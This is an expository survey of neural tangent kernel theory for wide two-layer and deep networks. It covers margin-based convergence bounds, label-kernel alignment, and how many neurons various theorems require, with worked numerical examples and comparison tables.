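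Such a network therefore also has the kernel method's weaknesses. E and colleagues consider Barron space, which combines the functions of moderate norm for every distribution of hidden neurons, not just the one used at initialisation. For any n training inputs in d dimensions and any initial weights, there is a function of Barron norm at most Q for which the kernel predictor's error is at least of order Q/(d(n + 1)^(1/d)). In ten dimensions, halving this lower bound takes about 1,000 times as many examples. Stopping early does not help, because the bound holds throughout training. By contrast, a network trained with a suitable penalty on its weights has an error of order Q/√n, apart from logarithmic factors, so four times as many examples halve the guaranteed error.

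E and colleagues trained a two-layer network and a random-feature model on 50 examples in ten dimensions, with the single neuron max(0, x₁) as the target. With four hidden neurons, the network learned the target and predicted well on new data, but the random-feature model's training did not converge. With 50 neurons, the network was faster and slightly more accurate than the random-feature model. With 1,000 neurons, the two models behaved almost identically, and the network no longer generalised well as the small network had.

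E and colleagues concluded that without explicit regularisation, two-layer networks are likely to generalise no better than the kernel method. They did not rule out an advantage at other combinations of width, sample size and training time. They noted that a factor of 1/m in front of the network would remove the difference in speed between the layers, and the proof depends on that difference.

### How closely labels align with the tangent kernel

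If a wide network follows a fixed kernel, the kernel and the labels together should determine its training curve. In *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime*, Marreddy and Liu (2026) measured how the labels relate to the kernel in five-layer convolutional and fully connected networks on several image datasets. Apart from the few largest eigenvalues, (vᵢ·y)² was roughly proportional to λᵢ². For the initial error r, the difference between the network's first predictions and the labels, (vᵢ·r)² was roughly proportional to λᵢ.

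They attribute this to the tendency of similar inputs to have similar labels. Two inputs at a small angle θ produce an eigenvalue of order θ, with eigenvector (1, −1)/√2. If the two labels differ by at most a constant times θ, their squared projection onto this eigenvector, (y₁ − y₂)²/2, is at most of order θ², which matches the exponent 2. This only bounds the projection from above, so it does not prove the proportionality.

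To bound the training loss, Marreddy and Liu assume that (vᵢ·r)² lies close to cλᵢ for every i, with one constant c. Substituting this into the sum over eigenvectors shows that the loss after t steps is close to

(c/2) Σᵢ λᵢ(1 − ηλᵢ)²ᵗ,

with matching upper and lower bounds. The classical bound instead multiplies the whole initial loss by (1 − ηλ0)ᵗ, although under this assumption the slow directions carry little of it.

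If the i-th eigenvalue falls like i^(−q) with q > 1, reaching a loss of ε takes at most order ε^(−q/(q−1)) steps, whereas the bound based on the smallest eigenvalue is of order n^q. Both bounds leave out a common factor of log(1/ε)/η. For q = 2, ε = 0.01 and n = 10,000, they are 10⁴ and 10⁸ respectively.

Marreddy and Liu compared both bounds with measured training curves over 200 steps of full gradient descent on 1,000 images. The classical bound stayed almost flat while the measured loss fell quickly, and the new bound followed the measured loss closely. But the theorem assumes the alignment for all eigenvalues, including the largest, where the measurements deviate from it. It also assumes a smooth network, whereas the tested networks used ReLUs. Its width condition still contains high powers of 1/λ0.

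They also apply the alignment to Arora and colleagues' test-error bound and state a result of order tr(K)/n, where tr(K) is the sum of the eigenvalues. But if (vᵢ·y)² = cλᵢ², the main term is √(2c·tr(K)/n). For the two-layer network with fixed output weights, tr(K) is n/2, so the main term equals √c, and the bound improves with more data only if c shrinks.

The whole analysis requires small steps so that the kernel stays fixed. Larger steps change the kernel during training, and *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) reports that the labels then align more strongly with the leading eigenvectors of the final kernel.

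## Ji and Telgarsky's 2019 theorem: classification with a margin

The theorems of Du and colleagues and of Arora and colleagues depend on the least eigenvalue λ0 because they concern exact fitting, which requires every prediction to match its label. Classification requires only that each prediction have the correct sign. For example, suppose the inputs −1, 0.5 and 1 have labels −1, 1 and 1, and the features are Φ(x) = (1, x), so that every predictor is a straight line. No straight line fits all three labels, and the least eigenvalue of the Gram matrix is zero. But the line (1 + 4x)/3 takes the values −1, 1 and 5/3, so it classifies all three inputs correctly.

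*Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2019) replaces λ0 with a margin, which measures how clearly a linear predictor on the gradient features can separate the two classes. For a fixed margin, the required width grows only with powers of the logarithms of n, 1/ε and 1/δ.

### The margin assumption

Suppose that some function v assigns to every possible hidden weight vector w a vector v(w) of length at most 1, such that

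yᵢ E[v(w)·xᵢ 1[w·xᵢ > 0]] ≥ γ for every training example i,

with the expectation over a standard normal w. The number γ > 0 is the margin. It cannot exceed ½, because each input switches on only half of all neurons. If a linear function of length 1 separates the inputs themselves with margin γ₀, the same vector serves for every w, and γ is at least γ₀/2.

The bound on the length of v(w) applies to every neuron separately. A bound on the kernel norm would limit only the average of ‖v(w)‖², so ‖v(w)‖ could be very large for a few neurons, which would then have to move far in a finite network. Rahimi and Recht's condition on |α(w)| serves the same purpose for neuron features.

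Let γ₁ be the largest margin that any predictor of kernel norm 1 achieves without the bound on individual neurons. Then γ is at most γ₁, and Ji and Telgarsky show that a margin of at least γ₁² is always possible with that bound. Since γ₁² is at least λ0/n, a positive least eigenvalue guarantees a positive margin. The converse is false, because two identical inputs with the same label make λ0 zero without reducing the margin.

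Unlike λ0, the margin γ depends on the labels. For two inputs 0.1 radian apart, the best γ is about 0.5 if the labels are equal and about 0.04 if they are opposite, while λ0 is 0.018 in both cases.

Nitanda, Chinot and Suzuki (2019) introduced this assumption for smooth activations in *Gradient Descent can Learn Less Over-parameterized Two-layer Neural Networks on Classification Problems*, whose first version preceded Ji and Telgarsky's paper. They also explain why it is enough. Under the logistic loss, every example always pulls its prediction towards the correct side, so the vector of the n pulls has the form (α₁y₁, …, αₙyₙ) with no αᵢ negative. Training can stall only if the Gram matrix maps a vector of this form close to zero, and a margin of γ rules that out. Under the squared loss, a prediction can overshoot its label, so the error vector can point in any direction, and the proof has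 to control every direction.

### The theorem

The network is the one that Du and colleagues studied, but the loss is now the logistic loss averaged over the examples. Define

λ = 4(√(2 ln(4n/δ)) + ln(4/ε))/γ,

which is a distance in weight space and not an eigenvalue. The conditions are these:

- The width m is at least 4096λ²/γ⁶.
- The step size η is at most 1.
- Gradient descent runs for T = 2λ²/(ηε) steps, rounded up.

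Then, with probability at least 1 − 3δ, the training loss averaged over the run is at most ε, and no neuron's weight vector moves more than 4λ/(γ√m) from its initial value. The run takes on the order of 1/ε steps, up to logarithmic factors.

For a guarantee on new data, the margin condition must hold for almost every example the distribution can produce, not just for the training set. About 1/(γ⁴ε²) training examples are then enough to reduce the share of misclassified new examples to ε, again ignoring logarithmic factors. Stochastic gradient descent with a fresh example at each step needs only about 1/(γ²ε) examples, but its guarantee is for the error averaged over the run. The condition excludes label noise because no predictor has a positive margin if the same input can appear with either label.

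### A separator at initialisation

The proof again uses a comparator. To build it, shift neuron r from its initial position by aᵣv(wᵣ⁰)/√m. All m shifts together have length at most 1. With the features frozen at initialisation, they raise yᵢf(xᵢ) by

(1/m) Σᵣ yᵢ v(wᵣ⁰)·xᵢ 1[wᵣ⁰·xᵢ > 0],

an average of m independent terms between −1 and 1, each with expectation at least γ. By Hoeffding's inequality, this average is at least γ − √(2 ln(n/δ)/m) for all n examples at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of examples enters only through a logarithm, because the proof needs n accurate averages and not an accurate n by n matrix. For n = 10,000, δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.1, about 11,000 neurons are enough to separate the training set with half the margin.

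The comparator W* is the initial weights plus λ times these shifts. It must offset the initial output, whose size is at most √(2 ln(4n/δ)) on every training example with high probability, and still keep yᵢf(xᵢ) at ln(4/ε) or more, where the logistic loss is at most ε/4. The formula for λ adds these two amounts and divides by γ/4 instead of γ, which allows the comparator to lose three quarters of its effect when neurons switch on or off.

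Suppose that no neuron has moved further than R = 4λ/(γ√m). At the required width, R is at most γ²/16, or about 0.0006 for γ = 0.1. For a given input, at most a fraction γ²/8 of the neurons can then have switched. These neurons may reduce the margin of the shifts, but it remains at least 3γ/4. They also change the part of the output that comes from the initial weights by at most λγ/2. The need to keep this second effect so small sets the required width of 4096λ²/γ⁶ neurons.

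### Why about 1/ε steps are enough

A ReLU network's output equals the inner product of its weights with its current gradient features. Freezing the features at step t therefore gives a loss that is convex in the weights and equals the true loss at the current weights. The regret argument from Daniely's proof also applies.

In that argument, each step also contributes an error term proportional to the square of the gradient's length, so the steps have to become smaller as ε does. Under the logistic loss, the gradient's length is at most 1 and also at most the current loss L(Wₜ). The error term therefore shrinks along with the loss, and part of the progress at each step cancels it. This leaves

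ηL(Wₜ) ≤ ‖Wₜ − W*‖² − ‖Wₜ₊₁ − W*‖² + 2ηLₜ(W*),

where Lₜ(W*) is the comparator's loss with the features of step t, which is at most ε/4. The starting distance is at most λ. Summing over T steps bounds the average loss by λ²/(ηT) + ε/2, which is at most ε once T reaches 2λ²/(ηε).

### A perceptron argument for total movement

The proof still has to show that no neuron moves further than R. Let Qₜ be the average of 1/(1 + exp(yᵢf(xᵢ))) over the training examples, which is the average probability the network assigns to the wrong class. In step t, each neuron moves by at most ηQₜ/√m. Since Qₜ never exceeds 1, the sum of all Qₜ is at most the number of steps, but this bound grows like 1/ε. Li and Liang's limit on movement has the same weakness. Nitanda and Suzuki used a sharper inequality that still left a factor of √T.

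Ji and Telgarsky removed the factor with an idea from the convergence proof for the perceptron, which dates from 1962. Every step moves the weights along the comparator's direction by at least (3γ/4)ηQₜ. But the regret inequality keeps the weights within √2λ of the comparator, which lies at most λ from the start. The total progress along this direction is therefore at most (√2 + 1)λ, so

η Σₜ Qₜ ≤ 4(√2 + 1)λ/(3γ) ≤ 4λ/γ.

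Dividing by √m gives exactly the distance R. As in Du and colleagues' proof, considering the first step at which some neuron moves farther than R leads to a contradiction. Both the bound and the width depend on ε only through ln(4/ε).

### What "polylogarithmic" leaves out

For n = 10,000, ε = δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.1, λ is about 460 and the required width is about 9 × 10¹⁴. With η = 1, training takes about 42 million passes over the data, and the sum of all Qₜ is at most about 18,400 by the perceptron argument.

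The word "polylogarithmic" describes how the width grows with n, 1/ε and 1/δ when the margin stays fixed. Starting from the values above, changing one quantity at a time has these effects:

| Change | Factor by which the width grows |
|---|---|
| n from 10⁴ to 10⁸ | 1.3 |
| ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 | 2.0 |
| γ from 0.1 to 0.05 | 256 |

The logarithms are a minor part of the formula, which also contains the factor 65,536/γ⁸. Even for γ = ½, the largest possible margin, the formula gives about 2 billion neurons.

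The numerical guarantee for new data is even weaker. Every neuron stays within R of its start, so the Rademacher complexity of the reachable networks is at most R√(m/n) = 4λ/(γ√n), which does not depend on the width. The resulting bound on the test error includes this quantity as a term, and here it equals 184. Bringing it below 1 would take about 450 million training examples.

### Random labels

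If the margin shrinks as n grows, as it does when the labels are coin flips, the width is no longer polylogarithmic in n. With such labels, the average of the vectors yᵢΦ(xᵢ) over the training set, where Φ(x) is the feature vector of the tangent kernel, has expected squared length 1/(2n), because the cross terms cancel on average. No predictor of norm 1 can have a margin greater than this vector's length, so by Markov's inequality γ is at most √(5/n) with probability at least 0.9. Ji and Telgarsky print a smaller constant because of a slip in applying Markov's inequality, but the order 1/√n is correct.

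For n = 10,000, this limits γ to at most 0.022, and the width formula then gives at least 1.4 × 10²⁰ neurons. The width for random labels grows at least as fast as n⁴.

The required width is much larger in the worst case. Suppose that any two inputs are at least θ apart, and that each is also at least θ from the other's opposite. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's lower bound on λ0 then guarantees only that γ is at least θ/(100n³), which gives a required width of order n²⁴/θ⁸. With the same bound on λ0, Du and colleagues' condition requires a width of order n¹⁴/θ⁴. The margin helps when the labels have a simple relation to the inputs, but Du and colleagues' older theorem gives a better guarantee for arbitrary labels.

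### The noisy 2-XOR distribution

In 2018, Wei and colleagues introduced a test case in which the label depends on the input in a simple but nonlinear way. The first two coordinates of an input are (1, 0) or (−1, 0) if the label is 1, and (0, 1) or (0, −1) if it is −1. The other d − 2 coordinates are random signs unrelated to the label. Dividing all coordinates by √(d − 1) gives inputs of length 1. No linear function classifies them all correctly, because for any fixed choice of the random signs, the two positive points have the same midpoint as the two negative ones.

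Ji and Telgarsky construct v(w) from the neuron's first two weights, w₁ and w₂. If w₁ is larger than w₂ in absolute value, v(w) is the unit vector along the first coordinate with the sign of w₁. Otherwise, it is the unit vector along the second coordinate with the opposite sign to w₂.

For an input that starts with (1, 0), neurons with positive w₁ then raise the output and neurons with negative w₁ lower it. The two groups would cancel if they were on equally often. The random signs mostly decide whether a neuron is on, so the positive group is on more often by only order 1/√d. The first coordinate has size 1/√(d − 1), so the margin is of order 1/d. Ji and Telgarsky prove that it is at least 1/(60d), and evaluating their integral for large d gives about 0.23/d.

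The distribution has 2ᵈ distinct inputs, so even a training set that contains all of them has a margin of order 1/ln n. The width therefore stays polylogarithmic in n, but the powers are high. For d = 20, with n, ε and δ as before, the formula gives about 2 × 10²² neurons.

The margin also predicts how much data the kernel needs. Stochastic gradient descent on the infinite-width kernel reaches an error of ε with about d²/ε examples. For a fixed ε, this matches the d² examples that Wei and colleagues proved necessary for any classifier based on this kernel, up to logarithmic factors.

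The same data show that some polynomial dependence on 1/γ is unavoidable for this kind of proof. Among four points with the same random signs, a neuron can be on for some and off for others only if one of its first two weights outweighs the combined effect of the d − 2 others, which happens with probability at most 2/√(d − 2). If m is at most √(d − 2)/4, then with probability at least ½ every neuron is on for all four points or off for all four. The gradient features then give only linear functions on these points, which cannot separate them. In 10,002 dimensions, 25 neurons are therefore too few. Since 1/γ is of order d at most, the width must grow at least like 1/√γ, which is far less than the theorem's 1/γ⁸. A narrower network might still learn the data by moving its neurons further, but a proof could not start from separability at initialisation.

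### Earlier guarantees for the logistic loss

The main theorem of Cao and Gu (2019), in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Wide and Deep Neural Networks*, does not require a margin, so it also applies to noisy labels. It covers ReLU networks of any depth, with every layer trained by stochastic gradient descent. The expected share of misclassified new examples is at most four times the average loss of the best nearby linear predictor on the initial gradient features, plus a term of order 1/√n for fixed depth and distance, where n is the number of training examples. The theorem requires a width of order n⁷, which is 10²⁸ for 10,000 examples.

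They also adapt Arora and colleagues' test-error bound to classification. Any targets with the correct signs and absolute values of at least 1 can replace the labels y in yᵀK⁻¹y. The smallest value of this quantity over all such targets is 1/γ₁², where γ₁ is the margin for the kernel K, so the bound is of order 1/(γ₁√n), ignoring logarithms.

The comparison below lists the requirements for an error of ε on data with a fixed margin, omitting logarithmic factors. Cao and Gu state their margin condition for neuron features, and the others state theirs for gradient features.

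| | Activation | Width | Examples | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and Gu | ReLU | 1/ε¹⁴ | 1/ε² | 1/ε² |
| Nitanda and colleagues, narrowest network | smooth | 1/ε | 1/ε⁴ | 1/ε² |
| Nitanda and colleagues, fewer examples | smooth | 1/ε^1.5 | 1/ε² | 1/ε |
| Ji and Telgarsky, full gradient descent | ReLU | polylogarithmic | 1/ε² | 1/ε |
| Ji and Telgarsky, stochastic | ReLU | polylogarithmic | 1/ε | 1/ε |

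Nitanda and colleagues reach these widths by removing the factor 1/√m from the network's output, so that each neuron has to move less. With the usual factor, their narrowest width rises to 1/ε². Their bounds grow only like 1/γ², compared with 1/γ⁸ for Ji and Telgarsky. For γ = 0.1, and ignoring constants, Ji and Telgarsky's polylogarithmic width is smaller than Nitanda and colleagues' 1/ε^1.5 width only when ε is below roughly 10⁻⁵.

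Chen, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *How Much Over-parameterization Is Sufficient to Learn Deep ReLU Networks?*, extended the polylogarithmic width to deeper networks.

### Faster rates from 2024 to 2026

Ji and Telgarsky's bound on the test error of full gradient descent falls as 1/(γ²√n), more slowly than their bound for stochastic gradient descent. Taheri and Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Generalization and Stability of Interpolating Neural Networks with Minimal Width*, obtained a rate of order 1/n for smooth activations. Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization and Generalization of Gradient Descent for Shallow ReLU Networks*, proved a rate of 1/(nγ²), optimal up to logarithms, for two-layer ReLU networks of polylogarithmic width. For γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, this rate lowers the number of examples needed from 10⁸ to 10⁴.

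The gain comes partly from the smoothness of the logistic loss. When the training loss is near zero, the gap between training and test loss is of the order of the squared Rademacher complexity, and squaring turns 1/√n into 1/n. Ji and Telgarsky had noted that this would reduce the number of examples to 1/(γ⁴ε), or 10⁶ here. Lei and colleagues removed the remaining factor of 1/γ² by treating two groups of neurons separately. The few neurons that may switch contribute little because each moves only a short distance. The rest form an almost linear function, whose complexity depends on the total distance moved.

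In *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) proved a rate of D⁶/(nγ²) for networks with D hidden layers. They assume inputs of length 1, paired neurons in the last hidden layer, and a separator of total length 1 on the gradient features of all hidden layers, with no limit on individual neurons. The comparable earlier rate for smooth activations grew exponentially with depth, and Chen and colleagues' earlier bound for deep ReLU networks fell only as 1/√n.

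The better rate requires a wider network. The conference version by Li, Lei and colleagues stated the result for a width polylogarithmic in n. The revised theorem requires a width of order n³dD¹⁶/γ⁸, up to logarithmic factors. For 10,000 examples, the factor n³ alone is 10¹². The theorem leaves open whether a polylogarithmic width is enough.

Li and colleagues also trained two-layer networks with only 128 hidden neurons on noisy 2-XOR data. They varied n with d fixed at 6, and d with n fixed at 64. The test error was about 0.15d²/n, in line with the predicted rate for a margin of order 1/d. In six dimensions, however, the distribution has only 64 distinct inputs, and 64 independent draws contain about 63% of them on average, so when d = 6 and n = 64, much of the test set also appears in the training set.

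## How many neurons the guarantees need

Proofs for wide networks require large width for two reasons. The Gram matrix at initialisation must be close to its infinite-width limit (concentration), and the features must stay close to their initial values during training (limited drift). In Du and colleagues' proof, concentration requires a width of order n²/λ0², and limiting drift requires order n⁶/λ0⁴.

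Training seems to need far fewer neurons than the guarantees require. In *Towards moderate overparameterization*, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2019) trained the hidden weights of small two-layer networks on 100 random inputs with random labels. They varied the number of neurons and the input dimension up to 25 and ran each combination ten times. With both the ReLU and the softplus activation, the boundary between failure and success was close to md = n, where the network has as many hidden weights as there are examples. For ten-dimensional inputs, that is about ten neurons. The boundary was sharper with 200 inputs.

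### From n⁶ to n⁴ with the same assumptions

Song and Yang (2019), in *Over-parametrization for Learning and Generalization in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, kept Du and colleagues' argument and tightened its probability estimates. Their main gain is in the drift step, which depends on the spectral norm of the change in the Gram matrix. This norm is the most the change can stretch a vector of length 1, and it limits how far any eigenvalue can move. Du and colleagues bounded it by the sum of the absolute changes in all n² entries. If every entry changes by c, that sum is n²c, but the spectral norm is at most nc.

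Song and Yang use the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which also equals nc in this case. This lets each neuron move a distance of order λ0/n instead of δλ0/n². The required width grows with the inverse square of this distance, so the change removes two factors of n.

They also replace Markov's inequality with Bernstein's. The share of neurons that start close enough to a boundary to switch is an average over independent neurons, so it rarely exceeds its expectation by much. Markov's inequality ignores this independence and costs a factor of 1/δ each time. With both changes, the width is of order

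n⁴ log³(n/δ)/λ0⁴,

with no new assumption. For 100 examples and λ0 = δ = 0.1, this is about 3 × 10¹⁴ neurons before constants, compared with 10¹⁹ from the original formula. The same estimates lower the power of n in Arora and colleagues' formula for training speed from seven to six.

Going below n⁴ requires assumptions about the data. Let H(w) be the Gram matrix of a single neuron w, with entry xᵢ·xⱼ if the neuron is on for both inputs and 0 otherwise. Suppose that H(w) never differs from its expectation by more than α in spectral norm, and that no two inputs have an inner product larger than θ/√n in absolute value. Song and Yang's guarantee then requires a width of order n²α(α + θ²)/λ0⁴, up to logarithms. Their proof applies the matrix Chernoff bound to the full Gram matrix, as an average of m independent random matrices, to control the spectral norm directly. It also bounds each neuron's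 speed more tightly, because a combination of nearly perpendicular inputs is much shorter than the sum of their lengths.

The width is of order n² if α and θ are constants, but α can be constant only if d is at least of order n. H(w) has rank at most d, and its eigenvalues add up to the number of inputs for which the neuron is on. The neuron with weights w or the one with weights −w is on for at least half the inputs, so H(w) or H(−w) has an eigenvalue of at least n/(2d). These matrices have no nonzero entries in common, so they differ by at least n/(2d) in spectral norm. Both lie within α of the same expectation, so α is at least n/(4d). For random inputs on the sphere with n larger than d, α and θ² are both of order n/d, up to logarithms, and the width is about n⁴/d².

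Song and Yang report a conjecture by Yin Tat Lee that about n neurons are enough, up to logarithms and quantities such as λ0. They also pose the harder problem of proving convergence with about n weights, the number with which the small experiments succeeded.

### Counting weights instead of neurons

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi state their condition in terms of the md hidden weights. Half of the output weights are positive and half are negative, with a fixed size that equals 1/√m when the labels are ±1. For softplus networks and between d and about d² random inputs on the sphere, gradient descent fits any labels if

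√(md) ≥ Cn

for some constant C. The number of weights must therefore be of order n², and the number of neurons of order n²/d. Each step multiplies the error by at most 1 − cd/n for a constant c, so about (n/d) log(1/ε) steps reduce it to a fraction ε.

The proof follows the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of the n predictions with respect to the md hidden weights. In a very wide network, its smallest singular value starts near √λ0. As long as it stays above half of that, the error decays, and all the hidden weights together travel a distance of at most order √(n/λ0). For a smooth activation, the Jacobian changes by at most order ‖X‖/√m times this distance, where ‖X‖ is the spectral norm of the matrix of inputs. The change stays well below √λ0 if

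m is at least of order n‖X‖²/λ0².

For inputs spread over all directions, ‖X‖² is of order n/d, which gives the condition above.

This argument needs fewer neurons than that of Du and colleagues because it bounds the total distance the neurons move, whereas they assumed the worst-case movement for every neuron. It also uses the singular value √λ0 instead of the eigenvalue λ0, which reduces the factor 1/λ0⁴ to 1/λ0². But it requires a smooth activation and inputs that are not concentrated in a few directions.

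A ReLU network needs more width because a neuron's derivative jumps when it switches, even if the neuron has hardly moved. A share of order R of the neurons start within a distance R of a boundary. Switching all of them takes a squared total distance of order mR³, so a squared total distance of D² can switch a share of order (D²/m)^(1/3). The condition for random inputs rises to √(md) ≥ Cn²/d, or about n⁴/d³ neurons. If the inputs are only assumed to be at least s apart from one another and from one another's opposites, the theorem requires n⁹‖X‖⁶/s⁴ neurons. This can reach n¹²/s⁴, since ‖X‖² can be as large as n.

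Oymak and Soltanolkotabi also analyse a baseline in which the hidden layer stays frozen and only the output weights are fitted. A width of about n log² n, divided by the least eigenvalue of the conjugate kernel's Gram matrix, is enough for this baseline to fit any labels. When n is much larger than d, even the softplus theorem needs more neurons, at n²/d. Theorems that need more neurons than this baseline cannot explain what training the hidden layer adds. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi argue that theory should focus on networks with only slightly more weights than examples.

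### The size of λ0

All of these conditions except the frozen baseline contain powers of 1/λ0, directly or through a related property of the inputs. Du and colleagues proved only that λ0 is positive. For the ReLU, expanding the kernel in powers of ρ = x·x′ gives a numerical lower bound. The matrix with entries (xᵢ·xⱼ)ᵖ has ones on the diagonal, and for large p its other entries almost vanish, so its least eigenvalue is close to 1. For 10,000 inputs whose pairwise inner products are at most ½ in absolute value, the off-diagonal entries in each row at p = 16 add up to at most 0.16, so the least eigenvalue is at least 0.84. The even powers from 16 upwards have a total coefficient of about 0.034, so λ0 is at least 0.028.

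Panigrahi, Shetty and Goyal (2019) prove in *Effect of Activation Functions on the Training of Overparametrized Neural Nets* that if every input is at least s away from the line through the origin and any other input, λ0 for the ReLU is at least of order (s/log n)^1.5. Adding examples without reducing s therefore lowers the bound only slowly.

The bound relies on the kink in the ReLU, which makes the coefficients of the expansion fall slowly, like p^(−1.5). For activations whose kink appears only in the second derivative, such as the exponential linear unit (ELU), Panigrahi and colleagues prove a much smaller bound, of order s³/(n⁸ log n).

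With smooth activations, λ0 can be zero or tiny. For σ(z) = z², every gradient feature is a combination of the d(d + 1)/2 products of two input coordinates. In ten dimensions there are 55 such products, so λ0 is zero with 56 examples. Low-degree polynomials approximate the derivative of the hyperbolic tangent very closely. For this activation, if n inputs span a space of dimension k, with k at most of order (log n)^0.75, then λ0 is at most exp(−c n^(1/(2k))) for some constant c. For n evenly spaced directions in a plane, 1/λ0 therefore grows faster than any power of n with the hyperbolic tangent, but only polynomially with the ReLU.

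Panigrahi and colleagues tested this on 10 and 50 evenly spaced points on a circle, placed in ten-dimensional space and given random ±1 labels. They trained networks with a million neurons. The ReLU network fitted the labels much faster than the others, and ELU was second, ahead of the smooth activations tanh and swish. The eigenvalues at initialisation were larger for ReLU and ELU than for tanh and swish, and they barely changed during training.

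The obstacle comes from combining a smooth activation with low-dimensional data. If the inputs span a dimension that grows like a fixed power of n and carry a little random noise, λ0 for tanh is at least an inverse polynomial in n. In a sample of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, Panigrahi and colleagues found an intrinsic dimension far above log n. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's width condition is better for smooth activations, but on low-dimensional data a small λ0 may far outweigh that advantage.

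Deeper networks can have many weights with few neurons, because the number of weights between two layers is the product of their widths. *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization* (2022) proves that, for a class of deep networks, the least eigenvalue of the tangent kernel is well away from zero once there are about n weights between the last two hidden layers, up to logarithmic factors. For n = 10,000 examples, two layers of 100 neurons have that many weights, so the whole network can have as few as about √n neurons. The bound covers concentration of the kernel at initialisation, but doesn't limit how far the kernel drifts during training.

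### Daniely's 2019 theorem: vector-valued features

Daniely's 2019 paper gives a guarantee for networks with paired initialisation that needs close to the smallest possible number of weights. For a convex loss of bounded slope, stochastic gradient descent comes within an expected loss of ε of the best function with norm at most M under the kernel of the gradient features. This takes about M²/ε² weights, up to logarithms, and M²/ε² steps. The same bounds hold for ReLU networks learning even polynomials of constant degree whose coefficient vector has length at most M. Before constants and logarithms, the formula gives 10,000 weights, or 100 neurons, for M = 10, ε = 0.1 and d = 100, while his 2017 theorem gives 10¹⁰ neurons for functions of norm 10 under the conjugate kernel.

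The saving comes from treating each gradient feature as a vector. A function of norm M has the form

f(x) = E[v(w)·x σ′(w·x)], with E‖v(w)‖² = M²,

where v(w) is a vector of d coefficients for neuron w. Averaging over m random neurons approximates f with a mean squared error of at most order 1/m times the mean square of v(w)·x. The usual estimate replaces |v(w)·x| by the full length of v(w), as if every input pointed in the same direction as v(w). For inputs spread evenly over the sphere, the mean square of v(w)·x is only ‖v(w)‖²/d. The error therefore falls to order M/√(md), and one vector with d entries is worth d separate features.

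This advantage depends on the inputs being spread over many directions. Daniely calls a distribution R-bounded if the mean square of u·x is at most R²/d for every unit vector u, and the required number of weights is proportional to R². Uniform inputs on the sphere have R = 1, as do inputs whose coordinates are independent random signs divided by √d. In the worst case, where all inputs are identical, R is √d and the gain of a factor d disappears.

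### Removing drift with large output weights

None of this width is needed to limit how far the hidden weights drift, because Daniely initialises the output weights at +B and −B with a very large B. Multiplying the output weights by B and dividing the step size by B² keeps the change in the network's output at each step the same, but the hidden weights move only 1/B as far. Paired initialisation keeps the initial output at zero however large B is. With B large enough, training is nearly identical to fitting a linear predictor on frozen gradient features. The output weights train too, but their contribution to the tangent kernel is only of relative size 1/B².

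Training is lazy here because of the choice of scale. The proof sets B to a polynomial in the dimension, the width, the number of steps, 1/ε and the inverse step size. Practitioners do not initialise networks this way, and Daniely leaves open whether the result extends to standard initialisation. The theorem shows that concentration alone requires very little width, but it does not show that an ordinary network of the same width would stay close to its initial features.

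### Memorising random points

Daniely applies the method to n random points on the sphere with coin-flip labels, where n = dᶜ for a constant c > 1. A point counts as memorised if the network's prediction has the correct sign. With high probability, a network with about n/d neurons memorises a share 1 − ε of the points in about n/ε² steps, up to logarithmic factors. Memorising all of them requires ε below 1/n, which raises the number of steps to about n³ but leaves the width unchanged.

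The general theorem would not give this result. Fitting random labels takes a kernel norm M of order √n, so with ε below 1/n the number of weights M²/ε² would be about n³. The proof instead writes down a function that fits the labels almost exactly,

f(x) = Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·x)ᵏ,

with a constant power k greater than 4c + 2. At x = xᵢ, the i-th term equals yᵢ. The other terms almost vanish, because random points in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular. In 1,000 dimensions, a typical inner product is about 0.03, and its eighth power is about 10⁻¹².

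The last step is to approximate f with m neurons at all n points. One neuron's contribution at a given point is a sum of n terms with random signs, each of order 1/√d up to logarithmic factors, so the sum is typically about √(n/d). Averaging over m neurons reduces the error to about √(n/(dm)), which is small once m is well above n/d. A cruder estimate that ignores the random signs would require about n²/d neurons.

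The omitted logarithms are large here, because the width in the proof contains the factor (log n)^(k+2). For n = 10,000 and d = 1,000, the ratio n/d is 10, but k has to be at least 8, so this factor is at least (log n)¹⁰, or about 4 × 10⁹. The result describes how the width grows with n and d, and does not guarantee that ten neurons are enough.

No network could achieve these guarantees with many fewer weights. A network with P weights can produce at most about 2ᴾ labellings of n fixed inputs, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, while n random binary labels have 2ⁿ possible outcomes. Memorising even slightly more than half of the labels therefore takes about n weights. For functions of kernel norm M, any network needs at least order M² weights, so only the factor 1/ε² might be improved. For spread-out inputs, the theorem also meets the challenge that Daniely set in 2017, because m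 neurons learn a class whose capacity is of order md, up to logarithmic factors.

Daniely notes that Fiat, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz had obtained a related result for the ReLU and the squared loss. They showed that a linear predictor on the gradient features can memorise n points with about n parameters.

The following table compares the number of neurons each result requires for random inputs on the sphere, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. Daniely's theorem guarantees correct signs, and the others guarantee an exact fit. Ji and Telgarsky's margin condition also concerns signs, and for random labels it gives a width of at least order n⁴.

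| | Activation | Neurons | For n = 10,000 and d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | ReLU | n⁶ | 10²⁴ |
| Song and Yang, any inputs | ReLU | n⁴ | 10¹⁶ |
| Song and Yang, using α and θ | ReLU | n⁴/d² | 10¹⁰ |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | ReLU | n⁴/d³ | 10⁷ |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | softplus | n²/d | 10⁵ |
| Daniely, large output weights | most common ones | n/d | 10 |

### A computer-checked theorem with explicit constants

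Most of these theorems leave their constants unspecified. Zhu proved a version in Lean 4, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof, so all the theorem's constants are explicit. The network has paired initialisation with output weights of ±1, and gradient flow trains both layers on the squared loss while the biases stay fixed. The activation must be bounded and differentiable, with a bounded derivative that changes at a bounded rate. Zhu verified these properties in Lean for tanh.

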